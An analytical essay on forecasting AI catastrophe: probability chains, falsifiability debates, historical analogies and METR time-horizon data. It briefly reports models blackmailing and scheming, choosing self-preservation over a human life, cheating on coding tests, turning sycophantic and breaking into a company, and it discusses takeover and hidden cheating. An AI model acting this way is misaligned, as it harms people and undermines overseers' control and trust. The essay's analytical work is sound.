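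Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the best-known estimate of this kind. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He estimated the chance that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070:

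| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
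| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Most of the doubt comes from the two premises at 40%. Raising both to 80% and leaving his other estimates unchanged gives 21% overall, four times his answer. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

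Critics of this method accept the arithmetic but argue that people choose the wrong inputs, for example by judging each step as things look today and forgetting to assume that the earlier steps came true. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling AI is hard or easy, and that each of six steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Judged from today, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 5%. But each step that comes true is evidence that control is hard, so the probabilities should rise from 60% to 75%, 84% and eventually about 90%, which multiply to 27%.

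Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, but a person can write down that assumption and still not fully account for it. Assuming the earlier premises also doesn't always make the next one more likely. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, that would be a sign that developers couldn't control it, but it would also give governments a strong reason to intervene.

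Another complaint is that people hesitate to say 98%, because it sounds overconfident, and settle for 90%. Over six steps, this lowers the combined probability from 89% to 53%. The more steps an argument has, the more this reluctance lowers the answer, and anyone can add steps by dividing one claim into two. Carlsmith checked for this with a version of his argument that had only three premises, and again got about 5%. This is some reassurance that the number of steps didn't produce his result, though he knew his earlier answer when he made the new estimate.

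The remaining objection is that an outcome may have several possible routes and need only one of them. Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that pessimists about new technologies tend to fixate on one route and reject it because one step looks hard, when other routes remain open. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about catastrophe. If four independent routes each had a 26% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 70%.

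That is too high, because the routes share steps. An AI might use hacking, persuasion or robots to take over, but every route requires that someone builds the AI, that it has the wrong goals and that those goals lead to conflict. Suppose each of these three shared steps has an 80% chance, which makes 51% together, and the rest of each route also has a 51% chance. One route then gives a 26% chance of takeover, and four routes give 48% if their remaining steps are independent. More routes can't raise the total above the 51% for the shared steps. Showing that a superintelligence would have many ways to win therefore does little to persuade someone who doubts that it would have the wrong goals.

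There may also be several routes to safety, such as better training methods, effective monitoring or an international agreement. But safety has to hold for every developer with a sufficiently capable system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 65%.

### What a date would require

To turn the argument into a dated forecast, a forecaster has to combine the probability of catastrophe with an estimate of when the machine will arrive, which means choosing a milestone that counts as arrival. An AI on par with Yudkowsky and Soares's "moderately genius human" could arrive well before a superintelligence, and an AI that can do all of a company's research might not be able to run a military campaign.

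The forecast also needs an estimate of the delay between the machine's arrival and the catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, separates the time until AI has a given ability from the time until people can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. These could be years apart. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, but that humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return that year.

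Suppose a forecaster gives the machine a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. She thinks it would have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe a year after it arrives. Her probability of catastrophe is then 18% by the end of 2028 and 41% by the end of 2030. If the catastrophe would instead come two years after arrival, the 2030 figure falls to 32%. A colleague who accepts her arrival dates and the one-year delay, but thinks the machine would have only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, gets 2% by the end of 2028 and 4.5% by the end of 2030.

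If both become certain that the machine will arrive in 2027, her figure for 2030 rises to 90%, while his rises only to 10%. In Carlsmith's estimate, only the first premise is about when such systems become possible, and raising its probability from 65% to 100% moves the total from 5% to 8%. A short timeline makes a catastrophe likely soon only for someone who already thinks the machine would probably cause one.

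The two questions are partly connected, because an early date leaves less time to understand AI systems, secure them and agree on rules. Christiano's worry about the next year is largely about this lack of time. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him calling it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Christiano thinks automated AI research could produce such AI faster than companies and governments could react. But a machine that arrives soon is also more likely to resemble present systems, whose behaviour people can study.

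People draw different conclusions from that behaviour. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AI better than any human expert. Ege Erdil, one of the three critics who called such stories unfalsifiable, puts the chance at about 20%. They agreed that the gap is not huge and that society needs a plan either way. They disagreed about how well such AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that most present systems seem "pretty nice".

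## What evidence can bear on a machine nobody has built

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much the "pretty nice" behaviour of most present AI systems reveals about later ones. Examining a superintelligence would settle the question, but nobody has built one. Any prediction about one therefore depends on a theory of how such machines behave, and that theory may predict nothing about the weaker systems people can test.

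Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction after it came true. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2035, and another gives 0%. If people are still alive in 2036, the forecasters' Brier scores are 0.81 and 0, where lower is better. The second forecaster therefore has a perfect score whenever anyone is alive to check, whether the true risk was one in a million or nine in ten. Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover is slightly easier to score, because some people might survive a takeover and be able to check the forecast.

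### Theories that predict only the last step

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, are writing partly in answer to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable, and ask instead for a theory that has passed tests on existing systems. They argue that if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, it is "functionally unfalsifiable", because nothing anyone observes beforehand could count against it.

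An observation supports a theory over its rivals only if it is more likely under that theory than under the others. If everything people will see before superintelligence arrives is equally likely under two theories, none of it can support one over the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a language model's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. This can be a good argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks training is equally likely to produce good or bad goals, and expects 95% of models with good goals and 90% of models with bad goals to behave well in tests. If the next model behaves well, her probability that it has bad goals falls only from 50% to 49%, but if it behaves badly, the probability rises to 67%.

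But she can't expect every result to make her more worried. Bad behaviour is unlikely but would raise her probability a lot, and good behaviour is likely but would lower it a little, so her expected probability after seeing the result is still 50%. Anyone who says that language models have made them more confident of catastrophe should be able to describe a result that would have made them less confident. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models that are easy to make friendly, and that they then said their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

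Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we trust the cookies after meeting many coworkers and learning that very few are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines.

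Good theories of distant events tend to imply something about the time in between, even if Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the outcome here is easy to predict although the route to it isn't. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will be next week, and climate scientists who make projections for 2100 also make them for 2040. A theory strong enough to justify 90% confidence in extinction would normally have implications for the next few AI models, even if it couldn't predict the date.

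### Is confidence in safety any better tested?

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both expect AI systems to become powerful agents that pursue long-term goals. They disagree only about whether those agents will treat people well once nobody can stop them. Their predictions are the same until then, so if the pessimist's view is untestable, the optimist's is too. To be sure that a superintelligence would be safe, the optimist also needs a theory about a machine nobody has built.

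This reply works only against optimists who agree with the pessimist about everything except the last step. Barnett and colleagues predict instead that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power and that developers will find and correct problems along the way. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is some evidence for their view, but all of it comes from systems that could not successfully resist correction.

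Yudkowsky and Soares believe developers will get only one attempt with a system that can resist them. If so, direct evidence will come too late for anyone to use.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that AI will suddenly gain the power to resist human control. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily, but it can't take over the world. AI systems could spend a long time in a similar position, able to resist control in some situations and not in others. The longer this period lasts, the more chances developers would have to correct their systems. A company that releases a new model every four months would have nine rounds of correction in three years, but only one or two in six months.

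Existing models can provide partial evidence in the meantime. In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six sorts of behaviour that they think fit their theory:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
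- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users towards delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are recognisably human faults, so they support a theory of "human drives" better than one of "alien drives". This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI goals will be strange, but it is much less reassuring about the danger, because a superintelligence with a human desire for self-preservation or power could also be disastrous. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone who favours making humans more intelligent, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should accept a superintelligence that is morally similar to people.

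They also say that the behaviours are rare. Rarity greatly limits everyday harm, which grows with the number of incidents, but it matters less for a takeover, which might need to happen only once. A fault that appeared in one conversation in a million would still appear about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, though they were not plotting to kill everyone. The break-in supports the pessimists' view, but less strongly than an attempt to escape human control permanently would.

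### What a probability of doom measures

Another objection is that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, often written P(doom), describe how strongly a person believes something and are not frequencies that anyone has counted. Yudkowsky's figure is at least 95%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's is 10–20%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's is zero. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with a figure from the London merchant John Graunt, who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the next year's records.

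The Cosmos Institute asks what outcome would show that someone was wrong to put the chance of AI going badly at 30%. Either outcome is consistent with that estimate, as with any single forecast between 0% and 100%. A weather forecaster makes enough forecasts for others to check her calibration. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, and a good record on elections, which have many precedents, is little help in judging them.

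Choosing precedents for a one-off event is difficult, and the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability. Extinction caused by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species, or a change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different starting probability, and the Cosmos Institute sees no principled way to choose among them.

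The institute goes too far when it calls internal consistency the only limit on a personal probability. A person who raises or lowers her estimate after seeing evidence has to follow the arithmetic of the earlier example, and others can check whether she did. But the institute is right that researchers have no tested way to turn a laboratory finding, such as a model deceiving its testers, into a probability of extinction. Early in the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could put hospital admissions into a model and compare its output with actual deaths, but AI researchers have no equivalent.

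The objection that a 30% estimate is unscientific applies equally to low estimates. A government that does nothing about the risk for this reason is acting as if the probability were small, which is no better tested. The Cosmos Institute suggests ways to act without a single number, such as funding several approaches, taking cheap and reversible steps first, and setting thresholds for observable harm in advance. The thresholds work only if some harm appears before the disaster.

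### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At least once, people have made a confident judgement about a potentially world-ending machine before anyone tested it. During the Second World War, some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread round the planet.

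Edward Teller calculated the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in the calculation and later said that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The first test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report of August 1946, but their wartime reasoning may have differed in detail.

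The reaction could spread only if newly heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Most of the loss occurs because hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it away, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists therefore had to compare the rate of energy gain from fusion with the rate of loss to radiation at each temperature.

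Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react practically every time they touched, and that all the energy released would stay where it could heat the air. Even then, they calculated that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin narrowed to a factor of less than three at around 100 billion degrees. But according to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In air heated on that scale, collisions between light and electrons would remove even more energy.

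In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory used the same theory to work out what would make such a disaster possible. They calculated that a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if the water held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does.

The 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" did not claim certainty. It said that some less simple way of burning might exist, that the experimental basis was unsatisfactory, and that more work was highly desirable. Any calculation of this kind may also contain a mistake. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand is seriously wrong, and in those cases the chance is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Very low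 and very high estimates of AI risk need the same allowance for error.

### Four kinds of support

The physicists relied mainly on tested theory. A prediction about an unbuilt machine can also get support from smaller versions of it, from similar past cases and from expert judgement. The two predictions compare as follows:

| Support | A bomb igniting the air | A superintelligence causing catastrophe |
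|---|---|---|
| Tested theory | Measured laws of radiation and nuclear forces | Formulas for how capability grows, but only analogies for goals |
| Smaller versions | Laboratory measurements of related reactions | Present AI models, which can't overpower humanity |
| Similar past cases | None | Other technologies, evolution or human upbringing, with no agreement on which is similar |
| Expert judgement | Experts could check the same calculation | Estimates from 0% to over 95%, with no shared calculation |

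AI has some tested theory. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the computing power and data used in training to how well a model predicts text. Researchers bet on them before the evidence was conclusive, and the Cosmos Institute counts those bets among the best calls in recent AI history because they could have failed. But scaling laws describe how capable a model will be, and no comparable formula predicts a model's goals from its training.

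People use analogies to predict what goals future AI models will have. MIRI's comparison with evolution suggests that training will produce goals nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is poor because evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Training can adjust every connection in an AI model directly, so they think it is more like human learning, in which children taught that lending money at interest is immoral reliably grow up believing it. Their argument is a good reason not to rely heavily on the evolution analogy, but children start with human brains, which AI models don't have. Neither analogy yields a numerical prediction that an experiment could contradict.

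The nuclear physicists' habit of exaggerating the danger doesn't work here either. They could assume the worst about nitrogen because nuclei can't react more often than they collide, and even that worst case was safe. Nobody knows a similar limit on how badly an AI's goals could turn out, so a forecast of catastrophe or safety based on assumed goals only restates the assumption.

Smaller versions of the machine provide better evidence for AI than they did for the bomb, because companies build more capable models every year and anyone can study how behaviour changes from one to the next. Such comparisons work well for properties that change gradually, but less well for decisions that depend on the chance of success. A model that would fail if it tried to seize power might have no reason to try, so the lack of attempts by weak models is only modest evidence about strong ones. But if models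 made more serious attempts as their chances improved, that would be strong evidence of danger.

Expert judgement depends partly on the other three kinds of evidence. Bethe's confidence was valuable because he could point to particular faults in a calculation and others could check them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that detailed knowledge of current AI is not enough to say anything with certainty about a hypothetical AGI. The paper focuses on whether AGI would transform society, not on whether the result would be good or bad. It argues that experts differ mainly on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether a machine can have real intelligence, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will keep accelerating. Hinton has attributed differences between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has said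 he is "mildly depressed".

Expert surveys also suffer from self-selection. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of respondents to the surveys in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run.

Fisher and Severini are right about certainty, but technical knowledge is still relevant. Someone who knows how companies train models can say a good deal about the next model, but less about a system several generations later that may work differently. Fisher and Severini want more philosophers, historians and political theorists in the debate. These scholars could expose hidden assumptions, but like the technical experts, they have no record of correct predictions about superintelligence.

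### The record of failed predictions

Critics point out that people have repeatedly predicted that technology would destroy civilisation and have been wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces the pattern to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through aerial bombing. That war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned of pollution and exhausted resources, and fears of nuclear winter and a world too hot to live in came later.

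Palladium finds the same mistake in each case. Intellectuals show that a disaster is possible in principle, and then they or their followers conclude, without good evidence for the timing, that it will happen soon. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest. The essay accepts that readers should judge each prediction on its merits, and that technology's destructive power has grown since 1918.

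The critics also argue from Yudkowsky's record. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is a good reason to distrust any date he might offer, but it counts for less against his argument about goals, which doesn't depend on a date. He now avoids giving dates, which protects him from another such failure but also removes a way for others to check his judgement. Shariatmadari fairly points out that someone can be right despite being overconfident, inconsistent and a serial predictor of doom.

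A traditional rule for repeated trials, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, can estimate how much a record of failed predictions should lower someone's confidence. It starts from even odds and gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) probability of success after n failures. After ten failed predictions of doom, the next would have a 1/12 chance of coming true, or about 8%. The record alone is strong evidence against a figure above 90%, but it doesn't support a figure near zero. The rule also treats a famine, a war and a superintelligence as trials of the same kind, which people dispute.

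People prevented some predicted disasters by taking the warnings seriously. Rich countries required factories to filter their waste in the 1970s, manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000. A warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts isn't proved wrong when people act. This defense is weaker for Baldwin and Ehrlich, because the war Baldwin feared did take place and Ehrlich expected disaster within a few years.

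Another problem is that only survivors can examine the record. Suppose ten past technologies each had a 20% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have had an 11% chance of surviving them all, compared with 90% if each risk had been 1%. But in either case, anyone alive to check would find that all ten predictions of extinction had failed. People disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, so it would be unwise to conclude that our survival makes the lower risk a full eight times as credible.

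Disasters that leave survivors avoid the problem. If modern technology often came close to killing everyone, we might expect it to have killed a third of humanity several times, and it never has. People alive today would also have seen the famines Ehrlich predicted, so the absence of those famines is evidence against his reasoning. Evidence of this kind is less useful for AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would either fail to take control or succeed completely, with few disasters of intermediate size.

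Sceptics of rapid change have also made mistakes. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, who argues that technological growth always levels off, fitted a curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected adoption to stop at about 72%. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%.

### Making predictions about the next two models

People who disagree about superintelligence can still test parts of their theories on the next one or two generations of models. In a review for Lawfare, Kraus identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. New models can provide evidence mainly on the first and last of these. A workable procedure would be:

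1. Take one step of the argument and state it as a claim about how models change as they become more capable.
2. Choose a measurement, an outside evaluator and a deadline before the next model is finished.
3. Ask people on both sides for the probability of each result. If their answers are the same, choose another measurement.
4. Write down which results would lower confidence in the claim, and by how much.
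5. Publish all of this, then repeat it with the following model.

One claim about future models is that penalising a model for cheating mostly teaches it to hide the cheating, and that this gets worse as models improve. To test this, an evaluator could give each new model the same kinds of coding task, with hidden checks that reveal whether it solved the problem or only found a way to pass the visible test. The evaluator might predict that, after training against cheating, the next model will cheat without the visible test catching it at least as often as the present one does. Someone who accepts the claim might give this prediction a 70% chance, and someone who rejects it 30%.

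Each result then changes the odds on the claim by a factor of 7/3, up if the prediction comes true and down if it fails. If the results for the two models are independent, they change a person's confidence in the claim like this:

| Confidence beforehand | Both predictions come true | One comes true | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 62% |

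Two tests of this strength should noticeably change the forecasts of both a confident pessimist and a confident optimist, but they can't make the two agree. The results probably won't be fully independent, since one company may train both models similarly, so the actual changes should be somewhat smaller.

The Cosmos Institute suggests other claims that could fail in this way. Researchers can test whether bad behaviour learned in one area spreads to others, and whether models that pass safety tests behave differently when conditions change. Optimists should make predictions too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making models safer by correcting them. They could predict that unauthorised actions per thousand long tasks will halve in the next generation of models, and say what they would conclude if the number doubled.

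The evaluator has to keep some tasks secret, or a company could train its model to pass them. A model might also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Pessimists can reasonably raise this possibility, but they need to do so before the test and propose a way to check it, such as comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. If they raise it only after a good result, no result could count against their view.

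Forecasters should also say in advance how likely they think a pattern in the next two models is to continue in a system strong enough to defeat its developers. If a forecaster puts this at 60%, the tests can't justify more than 60% confidence that the superintelligence will show the pattern, even if she becomes certain that the next two models do. A forecaster who thinks the next models provide no evidence about a superintelligence shouldn't change her forecast when the results arrive.

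## Whether test results predict performance in real work

Forecasters who rely on test scores assume that AI will improve at real work as fast as it improves on tests. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (21 November 2026) makes the strongest case against this assumption. Naam, an author and investor, argues that forecasters had to build their models without workplace data, and that the data now available contradict the best-known charts.

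### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents succeed at tasks inside those companies. He derived an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

He then estimates the horizons that METR's tests would lead people to expect. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so he can estimate a model's horizon from its ECI score. The estimates are roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's. By the same standard, the horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high.

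Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also accepts that METR's task lengths are how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise compares the person timed to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Dividing by ten would shrink the two gaps to about fourfold and threefold. The difference in expertise could therefore explain most of what Naam found, but probably not all.

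OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He says that from June to October the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. According to Faisal, Naam thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's trend alone would not produce a tripling. The best models' horizons on METR's tests double about every 3.6 months, which is 2.2 times in four months, so the gap would only have slightly more than doubled even if the workplace horizon had not grown at all. The tripling presumably comes from comparing OpenAI's data with a steeper curve, such as AI 2027's, or from a jump in index scores when a new model came out.

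Google DeepMind's figures cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. That claim depends on OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's figures can show

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups tasks by how long the company estimates a person would need for them, and estimates how often agents completed them on their own. By contrast, METR's original study timed people on many of its tasks and used software to check the answers.

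OpenAI reports success rates for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours. The logistic curve that METR fits to its own results can turn these into rough horizons, if the middle of each range stands for the whole range (2.8 and 5.7 hours, using geometric means):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
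| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October result supports Naam's reading of the data, since it also gives 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment that this calculation leaves out.

At 80% success, the horizon on real work hardly grew, as Naam says. At 50% success, it doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. Over the seven months, the gap between tests and work would have grown by about half at 50% success and tripled at 80%.

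The 80% figures are also much less reliable. No task in the table is shorter than two hours, so a 16-minute horizon comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. If the March success rate for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, March's 80% horizon would have been under 6 minutes, and the doubling time would have been about four and a half months. That change of two percentage points would turn a rapidly widening gap into one that hardly widens. Data on shorter tasks would make the estimate of the 80% horizon more precise.

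If 15% of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible, because the request makes no sense or a tool is broken, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, this cuts the 80% horizon to an eighth of its length but shortens the 50% horizon by less than half. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%. Naam says his conclusions hold under different allowances for such tasks, but an 80% horizon is a poor choice for comparing a clean test with a messy workplace.

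### Why tasks with automatic grading are easier

Naam and METR give the same main reason for the gap. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Whoever writes the marking program must first know exactly what a correct answer looks like, and in real work, figuring that out is often the hard part.

Lee describes some of the ways workplace tasks differ from tests. They often connect to other tasks and involve other people. What needs doing may be unclear, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

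Training makes the difference larger, because companies train their models heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 METR note by a main author on METR's original study, makes this point. It says that building gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all would be hard, because METR would have to make more realistic training tasks than the AI companies can.

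*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, argues that problems with known solution criteria tend to be closer to existing knowledge, which makes them easier for people as well as for AI. It also questions whether time measures difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't make Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. This is a good objection to treating horizons as a general scale of ability, but a weaker one to comparing many similar software tasks, where longer tasks usually are harder.

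The same doubt applies to METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the company's index measures easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic hasn't published success rates on its employees' tasks, so outsiders can't make Naam's comparison for the company whose progress has most affected recent forecasts.

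### METR's own evidence of a gap

In a January note correcting common misreadings, METR explains that a five-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person about five hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. AI usually finishes far faster. The horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length.

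Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work AI can take over. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

Horizons vary greatly between types of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. For reasons that are still unclear, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

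The note urges special caution about horizons of months or years. Every task in METR's suite was self-contained, while most months-long projects require people to work together. METR also had no tasks in which an AI works with a person over several rounds, so a three-year horizon would not show whether an AI could do a person's job alone for three years or only with regular feedback from a manager.

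In March 2026 METR compared automatic grading with human standards more directly in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. SWE-bench is a benchmark made from real problems in public software projects. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. As the title states, they would reject many AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests. A change can work and still be badly written or break something that the tests don't cover.

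The effect on the horizon can be large. Suppose maintainers would accept 70% of the changes that pass the tests, however long the task. A model would then have to pass the tests 71% of the time to produce acceptable work half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon and the typical curve from METR's data would pass that often on tasks of about 2.6 hours, so its horizon for acceptable work would be between four and five times shorter. That ratio stays the same as models improve if the acceptance rate and the shape of the curve don't change. There would be no 80% horizon until maintainers accepted more of the changes, because even a model that always passed the tests would produce acceptable work only 70% of the time.

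METR's newest work tests models' judgement. Models failed to design useful tests of AI for Kinniment and colleagues, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But there are signs of progress on the design task. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar".

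On the tasks that software can grade, the best models can now do what takes a person about a working week. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and few of its tasks require judgement. Two such tasks are enough to show that models are weaker at this kind of work, but not how quickly they are improving at it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

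### A gap that only delays the forecast

The main reply to Naam is that a fixed gap changes the level of a forecast but not its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues made this argument when they introduced the time horizon. They wrote that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI that could do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

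Naam accepts the arithmetic, and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His own gap of 33 times is five doublings, which take 18 months at the latest rate. The next table shows when AI would reach an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours) in real work, counting from October 2026:

| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time | One month of work at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
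| No gap | 9 hours | 3.6 months | January 2028 |
| Fixed gap | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | July 2029 |
| Gap widens slowly | 16 minutes | 6 months | June 2031 |
| Gap widens as the 80% figures above suggest | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

If the gap is constant, Naam's discovery gives people who expected fully automated AI research in 2027 reason to move that date by a year and a half, but little reason to change their view of what will happen afterwards. If the gap is widening as quickly as in the last row, forecasts based on METR's trend are of little use for predicting real work.

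Some of METR's evidence favours a fixed gap. When it measured horizons in several other fields, it found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR's original study also rated its tasks for messiness, and models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. One commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues from this result that messiness affects the level but not the trend. Another replies that METR's suite contained no very messy tasks. This objection is fair, because a trend across slightly messy software tasks is weak evidence about how well models would manage a research project.

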